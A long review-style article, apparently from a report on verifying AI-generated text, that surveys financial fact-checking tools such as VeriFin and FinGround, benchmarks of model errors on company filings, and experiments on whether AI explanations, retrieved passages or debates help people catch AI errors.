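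In a related method, *HoT* (2025), the model highlights the facts from the question that it uses in its answer. The paper estimates that highlights raise people's accuracy in checking answers by 3.3 percentage points on average. This average weights people's accuracy on right and wrong answers by how often the model is right, which is at least 80% of the time on most of the paper's datasets. It can therefore hide over-reliance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and highlights lead people to accept 5 percentage points more of its right answers but catch 30 points fewer of its wrong ones. Average accuracy still rises by 1.5 points ($0.9\times5-0.1\times30=1.5$). In finance, the additional missed errors could cost far more than accepting more right answers saves.

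### The table has to exist and be correct

SymGen needs structured data, and even a table may need preparation. The basketball data worked poorly when the model had to identify players by their position in a list, so the researchers gave every player a named entry. A PDF earnings report would need more work, because software would first have to extract the table and label its rows, periods and units.

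If the extraction software misreads 389 as 398, SymGen calculates growth of 3.5% and the tooltip shows 398 as last year's revenue, so the error looks like a fact. The reviewer can find it only by opening the original report, so a link should lead there and not just to the extracted table. MIT EECS also lists source data quality as a limit, and warns that a reviewer may not notice when the model cites the wrong variable.

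Warning a model about errors in a table may not help much. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared answers from tables with the errors marked and tables with the errors repaired. Marking the errors led to small and uncertain changes in accuracy. Accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher with the repaired tables than with the marked ones.

Much of the structure already exists for US companies, which file their main financial statements in XBRL, a format that tags each number with its accounting concept, company, period and unit. Companies can apply the wrong tag, and XBRL doesn't cover every table in a filing, but using it avoids most of the guesswork of reading a PDF.

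### Later work on filings and calculated figures

A SymGen model can still write a number without a reference. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a stricter display for official statistics and other structured data. The model links each number to a record of the indicator, country or company, date, value and unit. The display program then compares the number with the record under set rules, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place. It marks a number "verified" only if it passes, so a number without a record is never marked.

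The rules compare values but don't check what the sentence means. A sentence about growth in 2024 would get the mark even if it referred to the 2023 record and gave the 2023 figure. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee that the whole statement is correct.

Calculated figures need a check on the formula as well. In *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a language model works out which inputs, period and unit the question requires, and software looks up those inputs in the XBRL data. The software takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer. A solver then tests whether the answer is correct to the reported precision. If the software can't establish an input or a formula, it abstains.

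In the earnings example, a question about year-over-year growth would require the figures 412 and 389, so the software would accept an answer of 5.9% and reject 2.0%. A summary has no accompanying question, so the software would have to infer from the sentence which comparison the writer meant.

Across six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it rejected many correct ones. How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. On 600 questions about company accounts, VeriFin rejected 510 answers from the weak model Llama 3.1 8B, and 460 of them were wrong. It rejected only 40 answers from GPT-5.5, but 37 of those were right, so an analyst using the stronger model would find that almost every alarm was false. VeriFin raised some false alarms by making the same kinds of mistake it is meant to catch, such as checking a correct figure for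 2025 against data for 2026.

These 600 questions also suited the method, because Hall and colleagues built them from calculations declared in the filings. On 403 questions from another financial dataset, VeriFin abstained on 80 of GPT-5.5's answers, leaving about a fifth for a person to review.

Other tools find the cells after the model has written its answer. *TraceBack* (2026) scores such links separately by row, column and cell, which shows whether a tool tends to pick the wrong item or the wrong period. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into claims and cites the table, row and column for each. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs and repeats the calculation. It has to keep rows and headers together to do this. When it divided documents without regard to table structure, 23% of the citations pointed to misaligned cells.

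FinGround also rewrites claims it can't support. Of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained new errors, so Guo and colleagues offer a setting that removes doubtful claims without replacing them.

Twenty-four analysts at a financial firm also tried FinGround for four weeks, on 1,847 queries about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated it at least 4 out of 5 for practical use. The analysts reported 27 errors that the tool had missed, and just over half of these involved calculated figures whose inputs the search had not retrieved. The pilot had no comparison group, and the count of missed errors includes only those an analyst noticed.

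## Financial professionals reviewing AI summaries

The 24 analysts who tried FinGround were checking answers about company filings, which anyone can download. A colleague or a program can therefore repeat the check, which is harder in clinical review because few people can open a patient's record. Reviewers can also check many financial claims by calculation, which could not show whether a patient's "possible drug reaction" was an allergy. If a summary gives an operating margin of 12%, for example, they can divide operating profit by revenue to check it.

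Time pressure is a disadvantage for financial professionals reviewing summaries. Many companies report results in the same few weeks, and share prices can move within minutes of an announcement. An analyst may have several companies to cover in one morning, so a summary that takes an hour to check has lost much of its value.

### Earnings calls and client meetings

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news through its Terminal, launched AI summaries of earnings calls in January 2024. On these calls, executives present a company's results and answer analysts' questions. The summary appears next to the transcript, with the audio aligned to the text, according to American Banker's *Bloomberg launches AI-based document search for Wall Street*. Clicking a point in the summary opens the matching excerpt in the transcript, as BigDATAwire describes, and other links lead to the company's financial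 data. The financial data is useful because an analyst can confirm only what an executive said from the transcript. If the chief executive quotes an "adjusted" profit, for example, the analyst still has to look up the official one.

The analyst who uses the summary also reviews it. Bloomberg's own analysts helped train the models, but that doesn't mean they approve each summary. There is little evidence of the summaries' accuracy. Joyce Meng of Fact Capital, a customer quoted in InPublishing, says the tool's "quality and accuracy" give her team a big edge, but Bloomberg doesn't seem to have published an error rate.

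The bank Morgan Stanley has an AI tool, Debrief, that turns recordings of Zoom meetings with clients into notes and a draft email to the client, if the client agrees to be recorded. It uses two OpenAI models, Whisper to transcribe the meeting and GPT-4 to write the text. The research firm Celent reports that 15,000 financial advisers have access to Debrief, and that after a meeting the adviser gets a link to the notes, then reviews and edits both the notes and the email. The adviser decides whether to send the email.

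It is unclear whether each statement in the notes links to the recording. Advisers may need such links less than other reviewers because they were at the meeting. One adviser says on Morgan Stanley's website that they can review and send the summary while the meeting is still fresh. But a client's planned retirement age or tolerance for losses can't be looked up in a public filing or recalculated, so a colleague who takes over the client a year later would have only the notes and perhaps the recording.

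The published evidence is mostly about time savings. HR Grapevine (2024) reports that Jeff McMillan, the bank's head of AI, told CNBC that Debrief takes better notes than the average human. The same article estimates that the tool could save 500,000 hours a year, based on a million Zoom calls and one adviser's estimate that it saves half an hour per meeting. According to Nordot, a pilot that grew from 50 to 300 advisers covered "hundreds" of client meetings. The bank could have calculated an error rate from those meetings, but it doesn't seem to have published one.

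### How often models misstate financial figures

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured models' errors more carefully, using company filings. Each test hid a number in a sentence from a company's annual report and asked a model to restore it from the report's tables and the surrounding text. The main test set had 2,406 hidden numbers from 453 large US companies, with an average of 19 tables per report. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the numbers correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. The open model Llama 3.3 70B restored only 37.0%.

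The results for two of these models show how much the type of calculation matters:

| What the model had to do | Hidden numbers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a single cell | 1,606 | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| Compare one measure across periods or categories | 635 | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Combine two measures, as in a profit margin | 135 | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| Use three or more measures or several steps | 10 | 90.0% | 30.0% |

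GPT-4.1 got worse as the calculations became more complex, but Gemini did not. The paper emphasizes that even the best models failed on 10% to 20% of the hardest calculations. The main test had only ten of these, so each of those models made one or two mistakes.

Many of Gemini's errors were also less serious than they sound. It got the numerical value right 97.8% of the time, so in nearly three quarters of its failures only the unit was wrong or missing. The scoring rules count even a missing dollar sign as a failure, though a reader would hardly notice it. Errors of scale, such as "$150" for $150 million, are far more dangerous. Correcting these errors alone would have raised Llama 3.3's score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

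One example shows the limits of recalculation. A property fund bought 90% of a venture, which in turn bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, and the model had to work out what the fund had paid. A table showed that the reporting company's 18.1% share of the mortgage was $7.2 million. The whole mortgage was therefore about $39.8 million, and the fund paid 90% of the rest:

$$\left(62.1-\frac{7.2}{0.181}\right)\times 0.9\approx 20.1.$$

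The report gives $20.2 million, and rounding in the table explains the difference. Only Gemini produced this answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 left out the mortgage and took 90% of the full price, which is $55.9 million. A reviewer who repeats their multiplication will get the same figure, so to catch the error, the reviewer has to decide independently which calculation the statement requires.

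The test may make the three leading models look slightly better than they are, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the numbers that those models had all judged possible to work out. The test also required a model to fill in one number, whereas a model writing a summary chooses which numbers to include. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Guo and colleagues, who developed FinGround, measured errors in whole answers. Three financial experts checked 4,847 claims in answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two even older models. They found errors in 28.4% of calculated figures, 22.1% of comparisons and 19.7% of other numbers, but in only 8.3% of statements about regulations. Typical errors included placing a fall in revenue in the wrong quarter and misstating a growth rate. These rates are too old to predict how often a current model will fail,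 but a reviewer with little time can still use their order to decide what to check first, starting with calculated figures and comparisons.

A summary can report a loss as a profit, or the reverse, because search software gave the model the wrong passage. "Net income" and "net loss" appear in similar sentences, so software that searches using embeddings may treat them as near-synonyms.

### What automatic checkers miss

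An automatic checker could direct the analyst to doubtful statements. The main test of such checkers in finance is *PHANTOM*, a benchmark by Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025). Each item has a question about a US company filing, a passage from the filing and an answer that is either right or deliberately wrong, and the checker has to decide whether the answer is right. The passages start at about 500 tokens, and the researchers extended them to as many as 30,000 by adding more text from real filings, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

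Thrift (2026) lists F1 scores for the short passages in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect checker scores 1. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest at 0.916, but it had generated the test answers, which probably helped. Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode scored 0.882, ahead of every commercial model in the test, while the small Qwen-2.5-7B did little better than guessing. Performance fell as the passages grew longer.

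Even the better scores may overstate how well the checkers use the evidence. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that in 15,443 pairs of answers from this benchmark, the wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0. A checker could score well by marking long answers wrong, but that would not help it find errors in an earnings summary whose true and false sentences are equally long.

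Chen and colleagues therefore had a model write new wrong answers of nine types and tested a checker on them. The checker judged 80.2% of the answers correctly. This is poor, because 89% of the answers contained a confirmed error, so flagging every answer would have scored higher. The paper gives two sets of miss rates that differ for most types of error, but in both the checker missed 6.8% of the wrong numbers and about a third of the reasoning errors (32% or 38%).

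Unflagged conclusions need more attention from an analyst than unflagged numbers. Suppose a summary correctly reports that a company reduced its debt by a tenth, then concludes that its interest costs will fall. If the company has just refinanced at a higher rate, that conclusion may be wrong.

A revised prompt raised the checker's accuracy to 95.6%, but the researchers also gave this version the correct answer. Nobody has the correct answer when checking a new summary, so 80.2% is probably a better estimate of the checker's accuracy in practice.

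Checkers also miss numbers more often when they are only slightly wrong. FinGround's checker found 90.2% of false claims overall, but only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the true value. Many wrong-period errors fall in this range because a company's revenue often changes little from one quarter to the next. In the earlier earnings example, the previous quarter's revenue of $404 million was within 2% of the correct $412 million.

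Chen and colleagues found that small edits were easier to detect than large rewrites. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they measured how much of the wording had changed, not how far a number was from the truth. By their measure, changing 412 to 404 and changing 412 to 900 are equally small edits.

Finance professionals can learn to recognize the causes of false alarms. Just over half of FinGround's false alarms came from words such as "approximately" and "roughly", and another 31% came from restated figures, which a company has revised since first publishing them. For a restated figure, the reviewer has to know which filing is current, because a link to the older one would make a correct statement look wrong.

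Naming the type of error is harder for a checker than noticing that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues' original checker chose the right type for only 44.7% of the errors. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 was good at noticing that a financial statement didn't match the transactions behind it but identified the type of error only about half the time. A reviewer should treat a label such as "wrong period" as a suggestion and still open the source.

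### Experiments with accountants, auditors and analysts

These tests measure software, but a person may ignore a correct flag or follow a wrong one. The best evidence on how finance professionals respond to AI suggestions comes from bookkeeping. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) studied software that suggests an account, such as "travel" or "office supplies", for each transaction and gives a confidence score. The accountant has to notice when the suggested account is wrong. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize firms.

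Accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even for uncertain transactions, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that senior accountants were more likely to step in when the confidence score dropped, while juniors often accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain. Tools that flag doubtful statements may therefore not stop less experienced reviewers from accepting them. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also use the suggestions too little. Seniors and juniors may handle different transactions, however, which could explain part of the difference in how they respond to low confidence scores.

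A randomized pilot avoids that problem. People with AI help categorized transactions faster and more accurately than people without it, according to a passage from the working paper in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). But these average results don't show how many of the AI's wrong suggestions people rejected. Choi and Xie have registered a larger experiment with about 300 accountants and plan to study errors, among other outcomes.

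Auditors provide the clearest case of under-reliance. An article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors received advice from a specialist whose conclusion was always the same but whose use of AI varied. Auditors who had first written about their weakest professional skills gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI and considered the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount this advice, and in the second experiment they gave it more weight than a neutral group did.

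The auditors had to decide how much to trust advice that contained no error. Giving good advice more weight is an improvement, but the confidence exercise might also make auditors more willing to accept bad advice. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a specialist whose conclusion is wrong.

Three senior finance professionals were much harsher in *FinReportBench* (2026). They rated 75 complete AI-written reports, from three models, on whether each was ready to use, and gave every one the lowest score, 1 out of 5. Their objections included the reports' structure, use of sources and risk disclosures. The scores show that experienced reviewers don't accept a text just because it is fluent. But because the reviewers judged each report as a whole, the scores are weak evidence of whether they would have noticed a wrong number in a well-presented one.

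Other experiments measured how AI affects decisions. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), professionals with more than five years in finance read analyses by GPT-4 and by human analysts. Both kinds of analysis changed some of the readers' investment decisions, but the human analyses did so more often. The researchers had picked analyses that changed a forecasting model's decision, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a typical AI analysis is. The readers also didn't have to find errors in the text.

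*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested whether bankers at a large European savings bank would spoil good AI investment advice by overruling it. Giving them the final say did not make the advice worse. This is reassuring about under-reliance, but it does not rule out over-reliance, because a banker who approved everything would not have made the advice worse either.

In a 2026 study in *Frontiers in FinTech*, 48 investment analysts, accountants and finance managers did five tasks with either an AI tool or a conventional accounting system. They finished about 51% faster with the AI, and expert reviewers rated their output higher. The study scored the finished work, so it can't distinguish errors that participants caught from errors that the AI never made.

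AI errors get past reviewers at work. In an August 2026 survey, 84% of executives trusted AI to be accurate, but 26% said AI errors had reached the board or an outside audience, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. The survey can't show what share of errors reviewers caught, because nobody knows the total number of errors.

### The nearest test of an evidence tool

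No study seems to have compared how many errors finance professionals catch in AI summaries with and without an evidence tool. The closest is the FinGround pilot, in which equity research and compliance analysts had to judge whether the tool's verdicts were right and report any errors it had missed.

The financial professionals strongly preferred a link to a row and column over a link to a paragraph, and said it let them verify a figure in seconds rather than minutes. They most valued explanations that stated the conflict in one line, for example that the source has $4.2 billion and the answer has $4.8 billion. An analyst can check this at a glance, unlike a general argument for why a statement is wrong.

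The pilot's numbers are less informative. Guo and colleagues report that the tool missed 3.8% of errors, based on 27 misses that analysts noticed. Those 27 are only 1.5% of the 1,847 queries, so the 3.8% must be a share of some other total, which the paper doesn't specify. In the laboratory, the checker had missed about 10% of false claims. The pilot's figure may be lower because analysts overlooked many of the same errors as the tool.

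Analysts overruled the tool at a steady rate, between 5.8% and 6.3% each week, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that alerts did not cause fatigue. But a steady rate doesn't show whether analysts examined the verdicts they accepted. The researchers worry that analysts may check less as their trust grows, and they recommend regular spot checks. One of the three researchers works for Stellaris AI, an AI company.

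A newer design, *EvidenceLens* (2026), arranges an answer's claims and the evidence in a grid. An analyst can see which claims the text, tables or charts support and where the evidence conflicts. In the earlier earnings example, the grid could show that the table supports the revenue growth but not the stated cause. The paper demonstrates the grid with example scenarios and does not measure how many errors analysts find with it.

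Finance would be a convenient field for the missing experiment. Researchers could plant wrong periods, accounts and causes in summaries of public earnings reports, then give analysts the ten or fifteen minutes they might have to review them on a busy results morning. Half the summaries would have evidence links. The researchers could settle most disputes about the numbers with the company's tagged data, so they would need far less expert labelling than the VeriFact study did.

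## Retrieved passages compared with AI explanations

In 2026, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran an experiment much like the one missing from finance, but with popular science articles. It compared passages from the source with AI explanations, two kinds of help that many checking tools show together.

### Three groups of 54

CSIRO had 162 members of the US public check AI-generated answers about wildlife research. Each person judged five answers for each of three articles: where the study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. CSIRO deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong.

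Participants clicked a button beside each answer for help. One group saw the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw only three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from the article. The last saw only an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer.

| Average | Full document | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
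| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, while a perfect reviewer would have accepted about 70%. This group was also the fastest, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so a company that measured only speed and accuracy might well choose explanations.

### How many wrong answers people caught

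Accuracy and acceptance together reveal how many errors each group caught. Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong answers that people reject, and $c$ the share of right answers that they accept. Accuracy $A$ and acceptance $P$ are then

$$A = c(1-w) + hw, \qquad P = c(1-w) + (1-h)w.$$

Subtracting one from the other and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A-P}{2w}.$$

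For the full-document group, this is $0.5 + (0.857-0.715)/0.6$, or about 74%. The same calculation for all three groups gives very different results:

| Calculated from the averages | Full document | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These rates are calculated, not published, but they fit the researchers' separate analysis of the wrong answers, in which the explanation group did significantly worse than the full-document group (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the paragraph group (by 1.78). The exact share of wrong answers makes little difference to the rates. If 4 of every 15 answers were wrong (27%), the full-document group would have caught about 77% of them, the paragraph group 85% and the explanation group 39%.

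People given an explanation missed more than half of the errors, and their accuracy held up only because they hardly ever rejected a correct answer. They were also as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had opened too little of the help, so these people had not simply ignored it.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for summaries with fewer errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment. With explanations, they would miss about 30 errors and reject 18 sound statements, for an accuracy of 95%. With paragraphs, they would miss 10 errors and reject 151 sound statements, for an accuracy of 84%. Accuracy would be higher with explanations even though people would miss three times as many errors. In practice, people would probably reject fewer statements once they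 noticed that errors were rare, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

### Help with searching and help with judging

The CSIRO researchers use older research on automation to explain the difference. People tend to perform better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they tend to become complacent, know less about the case, and have more trouble noticing or correcting its mistakes. Retrieved paragraphs automate only the search, whereas the explanations also gave readers a judgment.

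All three groups trusted the help they received about equally, but people in the explanation group rated their trust in the AI behind the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. The explanations seem to have made the original answers look more reliable. Alternatively, people may have accepted more answers and then concluded that the AI must be good.

The experiment can't confirm the researchers' account because the explanations, unlike the paragraphs, both recommended a verdict and restated the article in a model's words. To separate the effects of these two differences, the experiment would need another group of participants who see a neutral AI summary of the evidence with no verdict.

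For simple answers, such as the study's location, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats, accuracy was highest with the full document. Its lead over the AI explanations was statistically significant, but its lead over the retrieved paragraphs was not (p = 0.08). Many statements in a clinical summary also combine several facts. For example, a reviewer would need three separate lines of the note to check why a patient stopped taking metformin.

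People with paragraphs also accepted fewer of these combined answers than people with the full document. The researchers suspect that participants rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. This under-reliance could lead a reviewer to delete a real diagnosis from a patient's summary because the search missed the right note. A tool can reduce this risk by letting the reviewer open the whole document from the retrieved passage, which the experiment did not allow.

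### How much depends on the prompt and the participants

The 41% detection rate probably underestimates how many errors people would catch with many checking tools. Participants expected a different AI to check each answer and explain whether it was right, but the researchers had prompted the model to defend the answer. Its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept them in, which may account for some of the errors that people caught. A checker such as VeriFact, which is designed to reach the right verdict, should flag more of the errors for reviewers.

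The participants were also lay people with little at stake, reading articles for a general audience. A doctor can recognize medically odd statements and is responsible for the result. But a hospital record is much harder to search than an article of a few pages, so doctors may have more reason to settle for an explanation.

An earlier experiment avoids the problem with the prompt. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims about topics on Wikipedia were true. Other volunteers had written the claims to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 received each claim with ten retrieved paragraphs, judged whether the claim was true and explained why. Its judgments were right 78% of the time.

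People with the explanations judged 74% of the claims correctly, and people with the ten paragraphs 73%. The explanations took 1.0 minute per claim and the paragraphs 2.5. Again the averages were almost equal, but Si and colleagues also split the results by whether GPT-3.5 was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
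| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the AI explanation was wrong, people followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved paragraphs. The most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

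People who had only the retrieved paragraphs also did poorly on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, though these claims may have been harder. The search also missed some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of all claims, and GPT-3.5 was wrong more often on those. A reviewer who checks an AI verdict against only the passages the AI used can't make up for evidence the search missed.

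The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 16 people. The agreement with the CSIRO result is more convincing because the two teams used different texts, models and prompts.

### Does showing the source as well help?

A tool can show an explanation and the source together, as VeriFact-style checkers could. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, checking a claim with both took 2.7 minutes, slightly longer than with the source paragraphs alone. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people were 43% accurate with both, compared with 54% with the paragraphs alone. They seem to have given the wrong verdict some weight even though they took the time to read the source.

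*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with more encouraging results, had 208 people review AI verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, half of them wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group got no explanation, just the verdict and a certainty score.

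People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32% when given an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when given neither. The differences were not statistically significant, so explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance when people could open the evidence with one click.

But the explanations reduced how much evidence people read. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with explanations. The explanations discussed the evidence, so opening one document may often have been enough. In a long patient record, an unopened document might contain a conflicting result.

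The task also made caution easy, because people could either use the AI's verdict or do more research, and choosing more research had no penalty. A doctor with a full waiting room would lose time by making that choice. Warren and colleagues had changed the task because people in early trials read the evidence and ignored the AI. That behaviour would be ideal for reviewing a short text, but it would save no time.

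Where the evidence appears may matter too. Almost everyone in this study opened some of it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, tested sources that were links to outside websites. People clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time, according to Warren and colleagues. The sources still reduced over-reliance, possibly because people trusted the names of the websites. Reviewers can't rely on a source's name in this way when the links go to a patient's own record, because notes that support and contradict a statement may come from the same hospital.

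### Arguments for and against

Another remedy is to have the AI argue both sides. In the heart valve example, the AI might cite an older scan when arguing for "moderate" and the cardiologist's "severe" when arguing against it. The reviewer would then see both passages and could compare their dates.

Arguments for and against raised accuracy on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong from 35% to 56% in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but reduced it from 87% to 73% on the claims it got right. If $p$ is the share of claims that the AI gets right, a single explanation gives higher average accuracy when

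$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.73p + 0.56(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above 60%. Current models would easily exceed that on most summaries, so arguing both sides would lower average accuracy. It could still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a deleted true statement.

The loss occurred because a model can write a convincing argument for the wrong side. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, GPT-3.5 wrote a supporting argument that repeated the false ranking as if it came from Wikipedia, while the opposing argument correctly ranked him fifth. Readers without the source had to choose between two confident statements. Overall, arguments on both sides were no better than the retrieved paragraphs, so they are probably most useful to a reviewer with access to the source for finding conflicting passages.

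Later experiments mostly support the idea, though weakly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
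| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, and they still accepted more right answers than with the answer alone. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers further but hardly changed how many wrong ones people accepted. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so by a rough calculation even the gap of 11 percentage points between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. People rated the one-sided argument as helpful most often (83% of the time), so developers who ask users which design they like could easily pick the wrong one.

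In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar technologies, taking three short turns each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one statement, which could be the false one, made no significant difference to accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

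Part of the improvement comes from a low starting score, since guessing between two statements would give 50%. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged the debates. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The judges had no source to consult, so the experiment is more relevant to questions people can't look up than to checking a summary.

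Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a different kind of contrastive explanation with 628 people. Their software predicted which answer a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. People who saw these explanations improved more at making the decisions on their own than those who saw only a justification of the AI's choice, and they were no less accurate when working with the AI. This method could suit the training of junior reviewers, but the results don't establish that people would catch more of the AI's errors.

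### Doctors and wrong explanations

Medical training may protect against a misleading explanation. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI explanations of skin diagnoses on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people trusted the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong and found vague ones more convincing, but wrong AI help did not mislead the clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more cautious, reporting that clinical training sharply reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

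Other research is less reassuring. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found four in which experts followed AI advice less often than novices and seven that showed no clear relationship between expertise and following AI advice. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

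The form of the explanation may matter for experts too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description for every case. Some radiologists had no AI help. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help.

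When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed about 30% of the diagnoses explained step by step, about the same as when they saw a wrong diagnosis alone (31%). They followed 80% of the wrong diagnoses that came first in a list of alternatives. Such a list gives reasons for each diagnosis but no argument against the first one, which may be why it did not have the effect of a two-sided explanation.

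The radiologists could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, unlike CSIRO's explanation group, which could not check the explanations against the articles. But GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%) or put one at the top of a list (65%). The wrong cases therefore differed between the groups, and the step-by-step group had only four. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations no longer made a significant difference.

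## Sending only doubtful statements to human reviewers

In the experiments so far, people checked every statement. A tool could save them more time by accepting the AI's verdict where its confidence is high and sending people only the doubtful statements. Google DeepMind tried this on 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination was more accurate than either the AI or people alone.

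### Fifty votes on each sentence

The AI checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It labels each claim, and then the whole sentence, as accurate or inaccurate.

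The software runs these steps 50 times per sentence and discards runs with formatting mistakes, leaving an average of about 33. The majority label becomes the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agree with it becomes the confidence. People rate only sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less. For example, if 20 of 33 runs label a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61 and people rate it, but if 21 do, the confidence is 0.64 and the AI's verdict stands.

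The human raters came from Prolific and had only a short tutorial in fact-checking. In the first round, 475 of them together rated all 1,918 sentences without AI help, with five or six ratings per sentence. The researchers scored the AI and the raters against the majority label of three trained fact-checkers.

### Where the improvement comes from

The last row of this table is calculated from the other two.

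| Sentences | Number | AI alone | Human majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |

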